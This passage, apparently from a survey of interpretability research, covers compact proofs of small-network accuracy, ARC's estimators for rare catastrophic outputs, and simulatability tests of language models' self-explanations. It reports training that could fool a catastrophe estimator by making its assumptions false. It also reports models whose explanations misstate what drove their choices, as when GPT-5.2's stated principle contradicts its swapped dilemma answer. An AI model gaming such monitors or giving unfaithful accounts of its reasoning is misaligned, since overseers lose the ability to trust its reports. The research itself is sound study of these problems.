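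The way the head combines numbers makes most inputs redundant. Take the correct answer and any one wrong answer. Let $a_i$ be the raw attention score of the $i$-th number, and let $m_i$ be how strongly that number favours the correct answer over the wrong one, including the small direct effect. The difference between the two answers' final scores is

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{a_i} m_i}{\sum_i e^{a_i}}.$$

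The denominator is always positive, so the network gives the correct answer if the numerator is positive. If we ignore the small effects of position, the numerator is a sum with one term per input number. Its value on 50, 48, 31, 20 is halfway between its values on 50, 48, 48, 20 and 50, 31, 31, 20. If the network is right on both of those, it must also be right on the original input. All three inputs need to end in 20 because the last number can affect the attention scores.

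The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ such combinations. Each can appear in several orders, so the program uses the least favourable order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations (34 million) instead of the $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) needed to run every input, and it guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.953.

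Most of that saving comes from the architecture and would be available for any transformer of this type. To save more, a program has to avoid checking every combination of three values, which requires facts about what the network learned. The attention that a number receives hardly depends on the last number, and numbers well below the largest receive almost none. A program can therefore treat all sufficiently small third numbers as one case and assume the worst of them. It can also assume the most harmful direct effect that any last number could have. The resulting sub-cubic proof takes about $2^{21}$ operations (2 million) and guarantees an accuracy of 0.702.

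Taking several worst cases separately weakens the guarantee a lot, because they may not be able to happen together. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of two parts that both depend on the largest number. For one value of that number, the first part is 0 and the second is within 1 of 10. For another, the first is 10 and the second is within 1 of 0. The lead is never below 9, but a program that adds the lowest value of each part gets 0 + (−1) = −1 and cannot certify anything. If it first moves the second part's average for each largest number into the first part, the first part is 10 in both cases and the second is at least −1, which gives the true minimum of 9. Without this trick, the guarantee from the sub-cubic proof drops from 0.702 to 0.349.

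| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention simplified to depend mainly on size | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 | $2^{12}$ |

The last column gives the unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. A proof that runs every input uses no structure, so a complete description needs a separate parameter for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the $2^{24}$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ in all.

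Across the 102 programs, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs seem to require understanding, but they call the correlation only suggestive. Some correlation was also to be expected, because they wrote all the proofs themselves from the same explanation. A better test holds the type of proof fixed. Proofs that treat attention as depending mainly on a number's size gave higher guarantees for networks in which this was closer to the truth. For one version of the proof, how close it was to the truth accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

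Copying was the only part of the proof the researchers could not shorten. They could bound it only by multiplying out the matrices, and they think this is partly because they don't know how the network copies 64 numbers through a layer only 32 dimensions wide. "It copies the largest number" is a good summary for a reader, but it contains too little information about the weights to replace the calculation.

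### Assuming the worst

Attention in these networks also depends slightly on a number's position. When Gross and colleagues set that dependence to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. For most purposes this is good evidence that position doesn't matter, but it proves nothing about the original network, because removing the dependence creates a different one. A proof has to establish a limit on the effect the position terms could have on any input. Gross and colleagues describe this as a pessimal ablation, in which they set the unexplained parts to the values that do the most damage instead of removing them.

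A worst-case bound usually overstates the total error because small errors rarely all point in the same direction. If 10,000 errors of 0.001 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but it could be as large as 10. A proof has to allow for 10 unless it also shows that the errors partly cancel. Adding up the errors would show this, but that may be the very computation the proof was supposed to avoid.

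The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. The network calculates its attention scores by multiplying several matrices, and the scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number receiving attention. This direction of variation is about 620 times as strong as the next. Gross and colleagues got a useful guarantee by simplifying the product of these matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee became trivial.

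They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why the noise in a network doesn't build up. If so, better explanations will not always lead to short proofs. An engineer could understand all of the network's useful computation and still have no quick way to show that thousands of accidental details don't add up to a failure.

### Beyond attention

Attention heads are easier to handle than the layers of ReLU units that make up much of a transformer, because a head mostly takes weighted averages. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a ReLU layer in a network that adds two numbers and wraps around at 59, so that 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into this layer and what comes out, but only by running it on every input.

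Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Each of its 512 units contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve. If the inputs are $a$ and $b$, and $c$ is a possible answer, the exact area is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The network does this for a handful of frequencies $k$. The curve is never steeper than 2, so each rectangle can only be wrong by a limited amount, and the same limit applies to every $a$, $b$ and $c$. Calculating it takes time proportional to the number of units.

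This guaranteed that the error in the layer's nonlinear part is at most 48% to 70% of the output, depending on the frequency. The actual error is 3% to 5%. Errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues didn't know how to account for that with little computation. The guarantee is an advance on running every input, but it covers only one layer's error and is far from a guarantee of the network's accuracy.

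Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to decide between rival explanations. Their networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier groups had explained such networks in incompatible ways, which is the disagreement that Ayonrinde and Jaburi used to motivate their list of explanatory virtues. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation and turned it into a program:

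1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far ahead the correct answer is in the idealised network. The explanation implies a symmetry that makes this lead the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so a single run is enough.
3. For each pair, limit how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit.

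The program doesn't rely on the explanation being true. If the explanation is wrong, the real and idealised networks are far apart, and few pairs pass the last step.

They tested the program on 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues examined those failures and found that many of the networks did depart from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the units it describes. A program based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network.

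The explanation may still be right despite that 0%, because whoever translates an informal explanation into a program may make more pessimistic assumptions than necessary. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a high guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation and a low one as only weak evidence against it. They also found that the intervention experiments that proponents of the earlier explanation had used to support it gave similar results on a network for which it could not be true. Passing those experiments, like a high IIA, was therefore only weak evidence for the explanation.

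### How far proofs had scaled by 2026

All these proofs took people a great deal of work for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to produce one automatically, at least in principle. It starts from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a single list of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a limit on the reconstruction error at layer $l$, let $K_l$ be the most by which that layer can magnify a difference in its input, and let $\delta_l$ be the new error that arises in moving from one layer's features to the next. Then

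$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the upper bound on the error after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times what a single layer adds.

The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They got informative limits for some individual layers of ReLU-type units, but none for the whole model. Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same unit, because the ReLU of a sum generally differs from the sum of the ReLUs. They therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlaps. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63% of the reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This should shorten proofs, because a program would have fewer combinations of features to check,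 but it doesn't yet give a guarantee for even a small language model.

Other methods can handle GPT-2 because they guarantee less. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) made the model easier to check by removing its normalisation steps and replacing some attention heads with short programs. It then verified, on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, a circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a finding about a single input and certifies it for a small region around that input. It succeeded in 40% of its attempts at whole-model guarantees covering the full vocabulary, and it applied its method to several consecutive layers only in artificial transformers of up to four layers.

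Compact proofs in the style of Gross and colleagues still gave useful guarantees about a whole network's accuracy only for one-layer networks on small mathematical tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate such proofs highly as a way to evaluate explanations, but acknowledge that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with the noise by settling for an estimate of what typically happens. Someone who sees 10,000 small errors, and has no reason to think they go in the same direction, can estimate that they add up to about 0 instead of allowing for a worst-case total of 10. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their study, now concentrates on estimates of this kind.

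*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with networks that have no learned structure. They are MLPs, networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, and their weights are random. The task is to estimate the average output of a single network over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results, but ARC's method estimates the average from the weights alone, without running the network.

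The first layer is easy to analyze because each unit receives a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs, which is also normally distributed. If this sum has mean 0 and variance 1, its average after ReLU is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006.

Later layers are harder because ReLU has made the values non-normal and the units are no longer independent. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues describe each layer by its cumulants, which are statistics that start with the averages, then the variances and covariances, then increasingly detailed measures of departure from a normal distribution. They calculate how each multiplication by a weight matrix changes the cumulants. At each ReLU they use an approximate formula and drop the cumulants above a chosen order $K$. After the last layer they read off the averages.

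This works in wide networks because a sum of many weakly related terms has a nearly normal distribution, so the dropped cumulants are small. The squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the network's width. Cumulants that describe the distribution of a single unit don't shrink with width, so the method handles them separately. When the researchers left out that step, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

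They prove that for any fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, the method reaches a given small error about $n$ times faster than sampling. In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four layers it was 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures are based on counts of arithmetic operations. The existing code spends most of its running time on other steps, which the researchers expect they can speed up.

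The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. In another experiment, it estimated the probability that an output unit would exceed a threshold. Using about as much compute as running the network on 5,700 random inputs, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30%. A random sample of 5,700 inputs would usually contain no instance of the event.

### The conjecture behind it

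ARC believes that something similar is possible for every network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls this the matching sampling principle. It says that for every type of network there is an estimator $G$ that does at least as well as sampling, if it has a suitable explanation of the network. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $\pi$ the explanation, $x$ a random input, and $c$ a second random input called the context. Then

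$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging the network's outputs on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs, and $G$ may take no longer than running the network on those inputs. The explanation can be at most about as long as the weights. The context prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer, because with the context there are far too many answers to write down.

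The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC admits it cannot define precisely. Roughly, the estimator should never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose the known structure of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the estimator checks 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must give $100/2^n$, unless the explanation provides a reason to expect 1s on other inputs.

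ARC defends the principle by arguing that any large departure from what a simple calculation predicts must have a cause in the network's structure, which an explanation can describe. Where there is no structure, checking inputs one by one should be no worse than choosing them at random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It implies, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

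The explanations in this conjecture are unlike most that interpretability researchers look for. ARC expects that they might be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. Such an explanation wouldn't compress the network or help a person predict its outputs. It only has to contain the information the estimator needs.

A method can also beat sampling without explaining the particular network. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve on ARC's estimates for random networks. One entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), used the same carefully chosen set of inputs for every network and scored 4.2 times better than random sampling. So a good score shows that a method is efficient, but not that it has captured anything about how a network works.

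### What assurance is lost

One of ARC's own examples shows the danger. A detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. An estimator can calculate this from about three million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe would take around $10^{18}$. But if the three conditions have a common cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. A proof would avoid this error because, without a demonstration of independence, it could not give an upper limit below one in a million.

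Even ordinary sampling can bound the error rate of a particular network, which these estimates cannot do. If 10,000 random inputs produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.03%, however the network works inside. The theorem about random networks shows only that the squared error is small on average across those networks. The network we are studying could be an exception, and we could not tell from the estimate.

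Training selects weights for their effects, so the weights of a trained network are no longer random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect this is because their method is reliable only for random weights, not for partly trained ones.

The explanation also needs to be trustworthy. In Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' program, a false explanation could only lower the guarantee. ARC doesn't require its estimator to check the explanation, because checking would multiply the running time by the number of weights, which ARC thinks would be too slow. It hopes instead to build the explanation during training, using an algorithm that records structure as it appears. This may be necessary anyway. Cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody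 could recover how it works from the finished code, and the same could be true of a network's weights.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher says that ARC usually makes its estimates by chaining together assumptions it can't prove, and that such an estimator may perform terribly. ARC believes that whenever an assumption fails, there is a reason that one could add to the explanation. But it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding such a reason in a network and using it, and the researcher says that continued failure to understand one would be "a huge red flag".

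An unproven estimate could still be useful during training. Ordinary training can't correct a failure that never appears in the examples, whereas a network could be trained to lower the estimated probability of that failure. But training could also lower the estimate by making one of its assumptions false, for example by making dangerous conditions occur together when the estimator treats them as independent. ARC's plan therefore depends on an estimator that stays accurate while the network is trained to lower its estimate, and so far ARC's theorems cover only untrained networks.

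## When does an explanation help someone forecast behaviour?

ARC's estimators are programs, so the explanations they use don't have to be readable. But someone who relies on a chatbot often wants to know what it will do with a particular request, and she has to forecast that herself or ask another model to. Simulatability measures how much an explanation improves such forecasts.

*Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses this standard to train language models to explain themselves, gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". A user who knows this rule can predict every refusal, so the rule is an excellent explanation by this standard, even though it doesn't describe the network's internal workings. It is still a bad rule for a chatbot, because it blocks harmless questions about history and lets through dangerous requests that use other words.

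### Two tests of prediction

Researchers use two main tests, both based on a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, a person predicts the network's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input and the network's output for it, then predicts the output after a change to that input. For example, she might learn that a network classified a part-time clerk as earning less than $50,000 a year, then predict how it would classify the same clerk working full time. The person or model that makes the predictions is called the simulator.

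A fair test needs two phases. For counterfactual simulation, they work like this:

1. The simulator receives an input, the network's output for it and a changed input, and predicts the output for the changed input.
2. The simulator receives the same information plus an explanation of the original output, and predicts again.
3. The researcher runs the network on the changed input and checks both predictions.

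Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to run such tests with enough controls to isolate the effect of the explanation. They tested people only on inputs whose explanations those people had not seen, since some explanations include the network's output. To get a baseline, they first showed people the same examples without explanations. They also used equal numbers of inputs that the network got right and wrong, so that nobody could do well just by giving the true answer. They required a prediction for every input, because otherwise an explanation that covered only a few easy cases would have looked better than it was.

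Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics to predict how networks would classify film reviews and people's incomes, with the help of one of five kinds of explanation. They analysed more than 2,100 responses twice, once by type of data and once by type of test. Only two of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement, and about one would be expected by chance. LIME, which lists and weights the features that matter most near a given input, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points. An explanation that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them.

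### Calculating the gain

The usual score is the simulatability gain, which is the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}.$$

If a simulator is right 70% of the time without an explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 percentage points. A simulator that is already right 95% of the time could never gain that much. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest improvement possible:

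$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

| Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with it | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 10 points | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points | 50% |
| 95% | 94% | −1 point | −20% |

In the first row, the explanation removes a third of the errors. On 100 questions, it might correct 10 wrong predictions and spoil no correct ones, or correct 22 and spoil 12. The difference matters to someone who will rely on individual forecasts, but neither formula distinguishes the two cases. The normalised gain also becomes unstable when there are few errors to remove. In the last row, one extra mistake in 100 gives −20%.

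A normalised gain of 100% may also be impossible, because language models choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. If a model gives its most common answer 95% of the time, no simulator can expect to be right more often than that. In the first row, this would limit the normalised gain to 83%. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and estimated limits of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were about 35% for both, so randomness explained less than half of the remaining errors.

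### The score belongs to the simulator too

The same explanation can get very different scores with different simulators. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated part of Hase and Bansal's study using a trained program in place of people:

| Simulator | No explanation | With LIME | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.7% | 81.9% | 11.2 points | 38% |
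| Program trained on 16 examples | 82.3% | 94.2% | 11.9 points | 67% |
| Program trained on 1,000 examples | 88.7% | 100% | 11.3 points | 100% |

The absolute gains are almost the same, but only the program with 1,000 examples could predict perfectly using LIME. The last row does not show that LIME gives people all the information they need.

People also disagree about what an explanation implies. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which brought counterfactual simulation to language models, gives an example in which a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because humans live for about 80 years. Some annotators thought this explanation was enough to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because it suggests comparing lifespans. Others disagreed, because it doesn't give the lifespan of a turtle or a shark.

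To reduce such disagreement, the paper treats prediction as logical entailment and excludes follow-up questions to which the explanation entails no answer. Simulation precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the prediction is correct. An explanation that entails very few answers can therefore have perfect precision, so precision has to be read alongside the paper's other measure, generality. Precision also isn't compared with a baseline in which the simulator predicts without the explanation, so it can't show whether the simulator needed the explanation.

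Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave people and models the same kind of task: predicting a language model's answers. The language model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and explained its answer. The simulator, either a person or a model, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, for instance about a sports car. Explanations helped a weaker simulator model gain about 30 points on average, and a stronger one about 15.

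For 28 human participants, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of about 15 in 700 predictions, which may be chance. The participants answered each question twice, so any real improvement could partly reflect the extra time to think. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth count the result as a modest benefit, but an explanation that raises confidence so much more than accuracy could do harm if people act on their forecasts.

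Participants' written comments suggest that they predicted the model's answers well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred how the model would answer a question about police officers.

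The results for people and models aren't strictly comparable. The human study used 50 starter questions and one model's explanations, while the averages for the two model simulators cover three models and many more questions. The model simulators could also decline to guess, so explanations may have helped them partly by making them more willing to answer. But on the questions that people also answered, the model simulator made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Model simulators like these are therefore a poor test of whether an explanation will help a person.

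### Ordinary decisions and surprising ones

Mayne and colleagues make the strongest case for letting language models explain themselves. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no decisions in seven areas, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, and whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable crash. Each model explained its decisions, and five other models then predicted its answers in cases that differed from the originals in at most two features.

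They kept the cases similar so that predictions would mainly test the explanation, not knowledge the simulator shares with the model. Suppose a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model's answer would be that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the simulator needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

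The explanations improved forecasts for all 18 models. The average gain across 7,000 pairs of cases ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points depending on the model, or 11% to 37% when normalised. The normalised gain varied even more by subject, from 6% on the crash dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

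In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model look for unexpected behaviour and investigate it by editing the prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. After the investigating model renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

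The researchers turned each investigation into claims that a specific edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were hard to spot because they came from hypotheses the investigator had thought worth testing.

Five simulators, from the small Gemma 3 12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, judged these claims with and without the model's explanation of its own behaviour. The explanations did not improve the simulators' accuracy for either of the two models tested. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models to give explanations like the investigator's. The new explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

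Another of their tests shows that this training can teach a model to give a kind of explanation without teaching it when that explanation is true. Users asked whether someone in a story had behaved badly and gave their own opinion, which sometimes changed the model's answer. Before training, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, almost never mentioned the user's opinion as a cause. Afterwards, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 82% of those where it hadn't.

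Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ, which seems right. Most decisions about heart disease follow familiar criteria, so a model that mentions the patient's age and chest pain will often be correct about what influenced it. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was unexpected, so the obvious explanation is more likely to be wrong. Their simulators also read the whole conversation before making the baseline prediction, which may have left less for an explanation to add. A difference in simulator strength alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because the untrained explanations didn't help the weak simulators either.

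Given these two results, a hospital might reasonably use a model's explanations to predict the model's decisions about ordinary patients, but an auditor who wants to know why a model did something strange has much less reason to trust its explanation.

Looking inside the model may not improve the auditor's predictions. Karvonen and colleagues gave simulators three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, and none improved the predictions. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier studies to uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such training often leaves an unusual concept in the activations that isn't in the prompt. In the new cases, the cause was usually something in the prompt itself. The tools typically detected both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One of the tools describes activations in ordinary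 language, and the connection was explicit in its descriptions for only 0.6% of the true claims.

### Which kind of explanation helps most?

Researchers can use simulatability to compare very different kinds of explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares a model's own explanations of its answers with feature attributions, which identify the parts of a text that most influenced an answer. The study used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, saw the model's answer to one question and predicted the model's exact answer to the other.

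| Explanation | Gain in exact matches, by model |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 points |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8 to 9 points |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| The influential parts, rewritten as fluent prose | about 2 points |
| The most influential words alone | −1 to 1 point |

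A fixed template that quoted the influential sentence worked much better than a fluent rewriting of the same kind of evidence, so more readable explanations weren't necessarily more useful.

Step-by-step reasoning was far more useful than justifications written afterwards, but Hong and Roth had found no such advantage in their other study. The choice of questions may explain the difference. A short justification of one answer is often irrelevant to another question about the same passage, whereas longer reasoning may happen to include the relevant facts. In one pair, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, so the simulator correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

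That piece of reasoning contains information about the passage that would help predict any competent model's answers. To check how common this is, Hong and Roth gave the simulator one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama 3's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore didn't depend on which model produced the reasoning.

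### Good predictions without the right causes

In a similar comparison, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Simulators did better with the model's own explanations, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from the unrelated models, which had no access to the network the simulators were trying to predict, still provided around nine tenths of the gain.

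A high score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes what happened inside a particular network. The explanations could still be right about the causes, since two models trained on similar text may well use the same criteria. Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged knowledge differently, by training two models, A and B, on the same data about A. Model A was no better than model B at predicting A's behaviour.

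Researchers can also train models to write reasoning that makes their behaviour easier to predict. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A simulator read the model's reasoning and predicted what the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, Hase and Potts had the model rewrite its reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, then trained it on versions that led to correct predictions.

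This training raised the simulator's score by 35 points on a measure that equally weights noticing a cue's influence and avoiding false alarms. The training did not generalize to cues against an answer. A similar procedure raised accuracy by only 2 points on more varied follow-up questions without cues.

A user worried about such cues would benefit from this training, even though the model may defer to professors as much as before. But the training rewards any text that lets the simulator predict the answer, whether or not the text helped produce that answer.

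A true explanation can also have a gain of zero, because the simulator may already predict perfectly without it or may not know how to use it. A gain of zero therefore means only that the explanation didn't help this simulator with these questions.

### Simulation as a causal relation

Some researchers use "simulation" for something closer to causal abstraction. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, considers a language model that plays the part of another system, such as a coin. The model simulates the coin for a given observer if the observer's own causal model of the coin is a causal abstraction of the language model. In symbols,

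$$M_O(\mathrm{Pr}_O) = \tau_O\big(M_L(\mathrm{Pr}_L)\big).$$

The left side is the distribution of outcomes that the observer expects from the coin. On the right, $M_L(\mathrm{Pr}_L)$ is the distribution of the language model's outputs, and $\tau_O$ translates those outputs into coin outcomes, so that the word "Heads" counts as heads.

Suppose the observer believes the coin is fair, and the language model responds to "flip a coin" with "Heads" 51% of the time and "Tails" 49%. This is an approximate simulation if the observer tolerates a difference of one percentage point, but it isn't an exact one. If the software always outputs the more likely word, however, every response is "Heads" and the simulation fails.

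Simulatability concerns individual predictions. A language model that produced heads exactly half the time would simulate a fair coin in Simmons's sense, but it would predict only half of a real coin's tosses correctly. Conversely, someone who predicts the equality circuit's output by counting ones is always right, although her steps don't correspond to the circuit's. Simmons's definition also allows for interventions, such as placing the coin heads up, but the coin example here leaves them out.

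### Simulators that ignore the explanation

A model simulator may answer from its own knowledge instead of using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where they asked language models to predict how a classifier would label texts, for instance whether it would label a short biography "dentist", "physician" or "surgeon".

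The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would correctly predict the classifier's output 50% of the time. But on several datasets, simulators that saw only the task and the label names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, predicted its output correctly more than 70% of the time. To reach 70%, a simulator has to make the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the texts the classifier gets wrong. Presumably the same ambiguous texts mislead both.

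Adding explanations changed few of the predictions. One method associated dentists with "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another listed words such as "Professor" and "Scholarship" as evidence against the label "dentist". Simulators scored 71.2% on average with either explanation. The differences between explanations were clearest when labels were hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance", so a simulator couldn't rely as much on its own judgement. Telling the simulators to imitate the classifier generally made them less accurate.

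Earlier researchers had tried to prevent the shortcut by replacing label names with codes such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the codes mean. They wrote a trivial explanation that only matches each code to its real name, for example "Class_0" to "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it contains no information about how the classifier works. Once the simulator has the real names, it can go back to classifying the texts itself.

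The measured gain will be too low if a simulator ignores a good explanation, and too high if the explanation gives away the labels or helps with the task in general. Ignored explanations can't account for the positive results of Mayne and colleagues, because an explanation that doesn't affect the predictions produces no gain. They are a more serious worry when a study finds no gain. Karvonen and colleagues address this in part by showing that their tools did change the simulators' predictions, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The trained explanations also made the strong simulators less accurate, so those simulators can't have been ignoring them.

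Poché and colleagues recommend several controls:

- Include more inputs that the network gets wrong, where knowing the true answer doesn't help.
- Test a trivial explanation that only reveals the labels, and distrust any ranking in which it wins.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the experiment enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
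- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve by itself.

Hase and Potts used a version of the first control, looking for follow-up questions on which the simulator and the target model disagree about the correct answer, so that the simulator's own knowledge is a bad guide to the target's answers. But if every yes-or-no question in a test were like this, a simulator could get a perfect score by reversing its own answers, so the test also needs some questions on which the two models agree. As a further control, Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanation with another model's, which shows how much of the gain comes from general information about the task.

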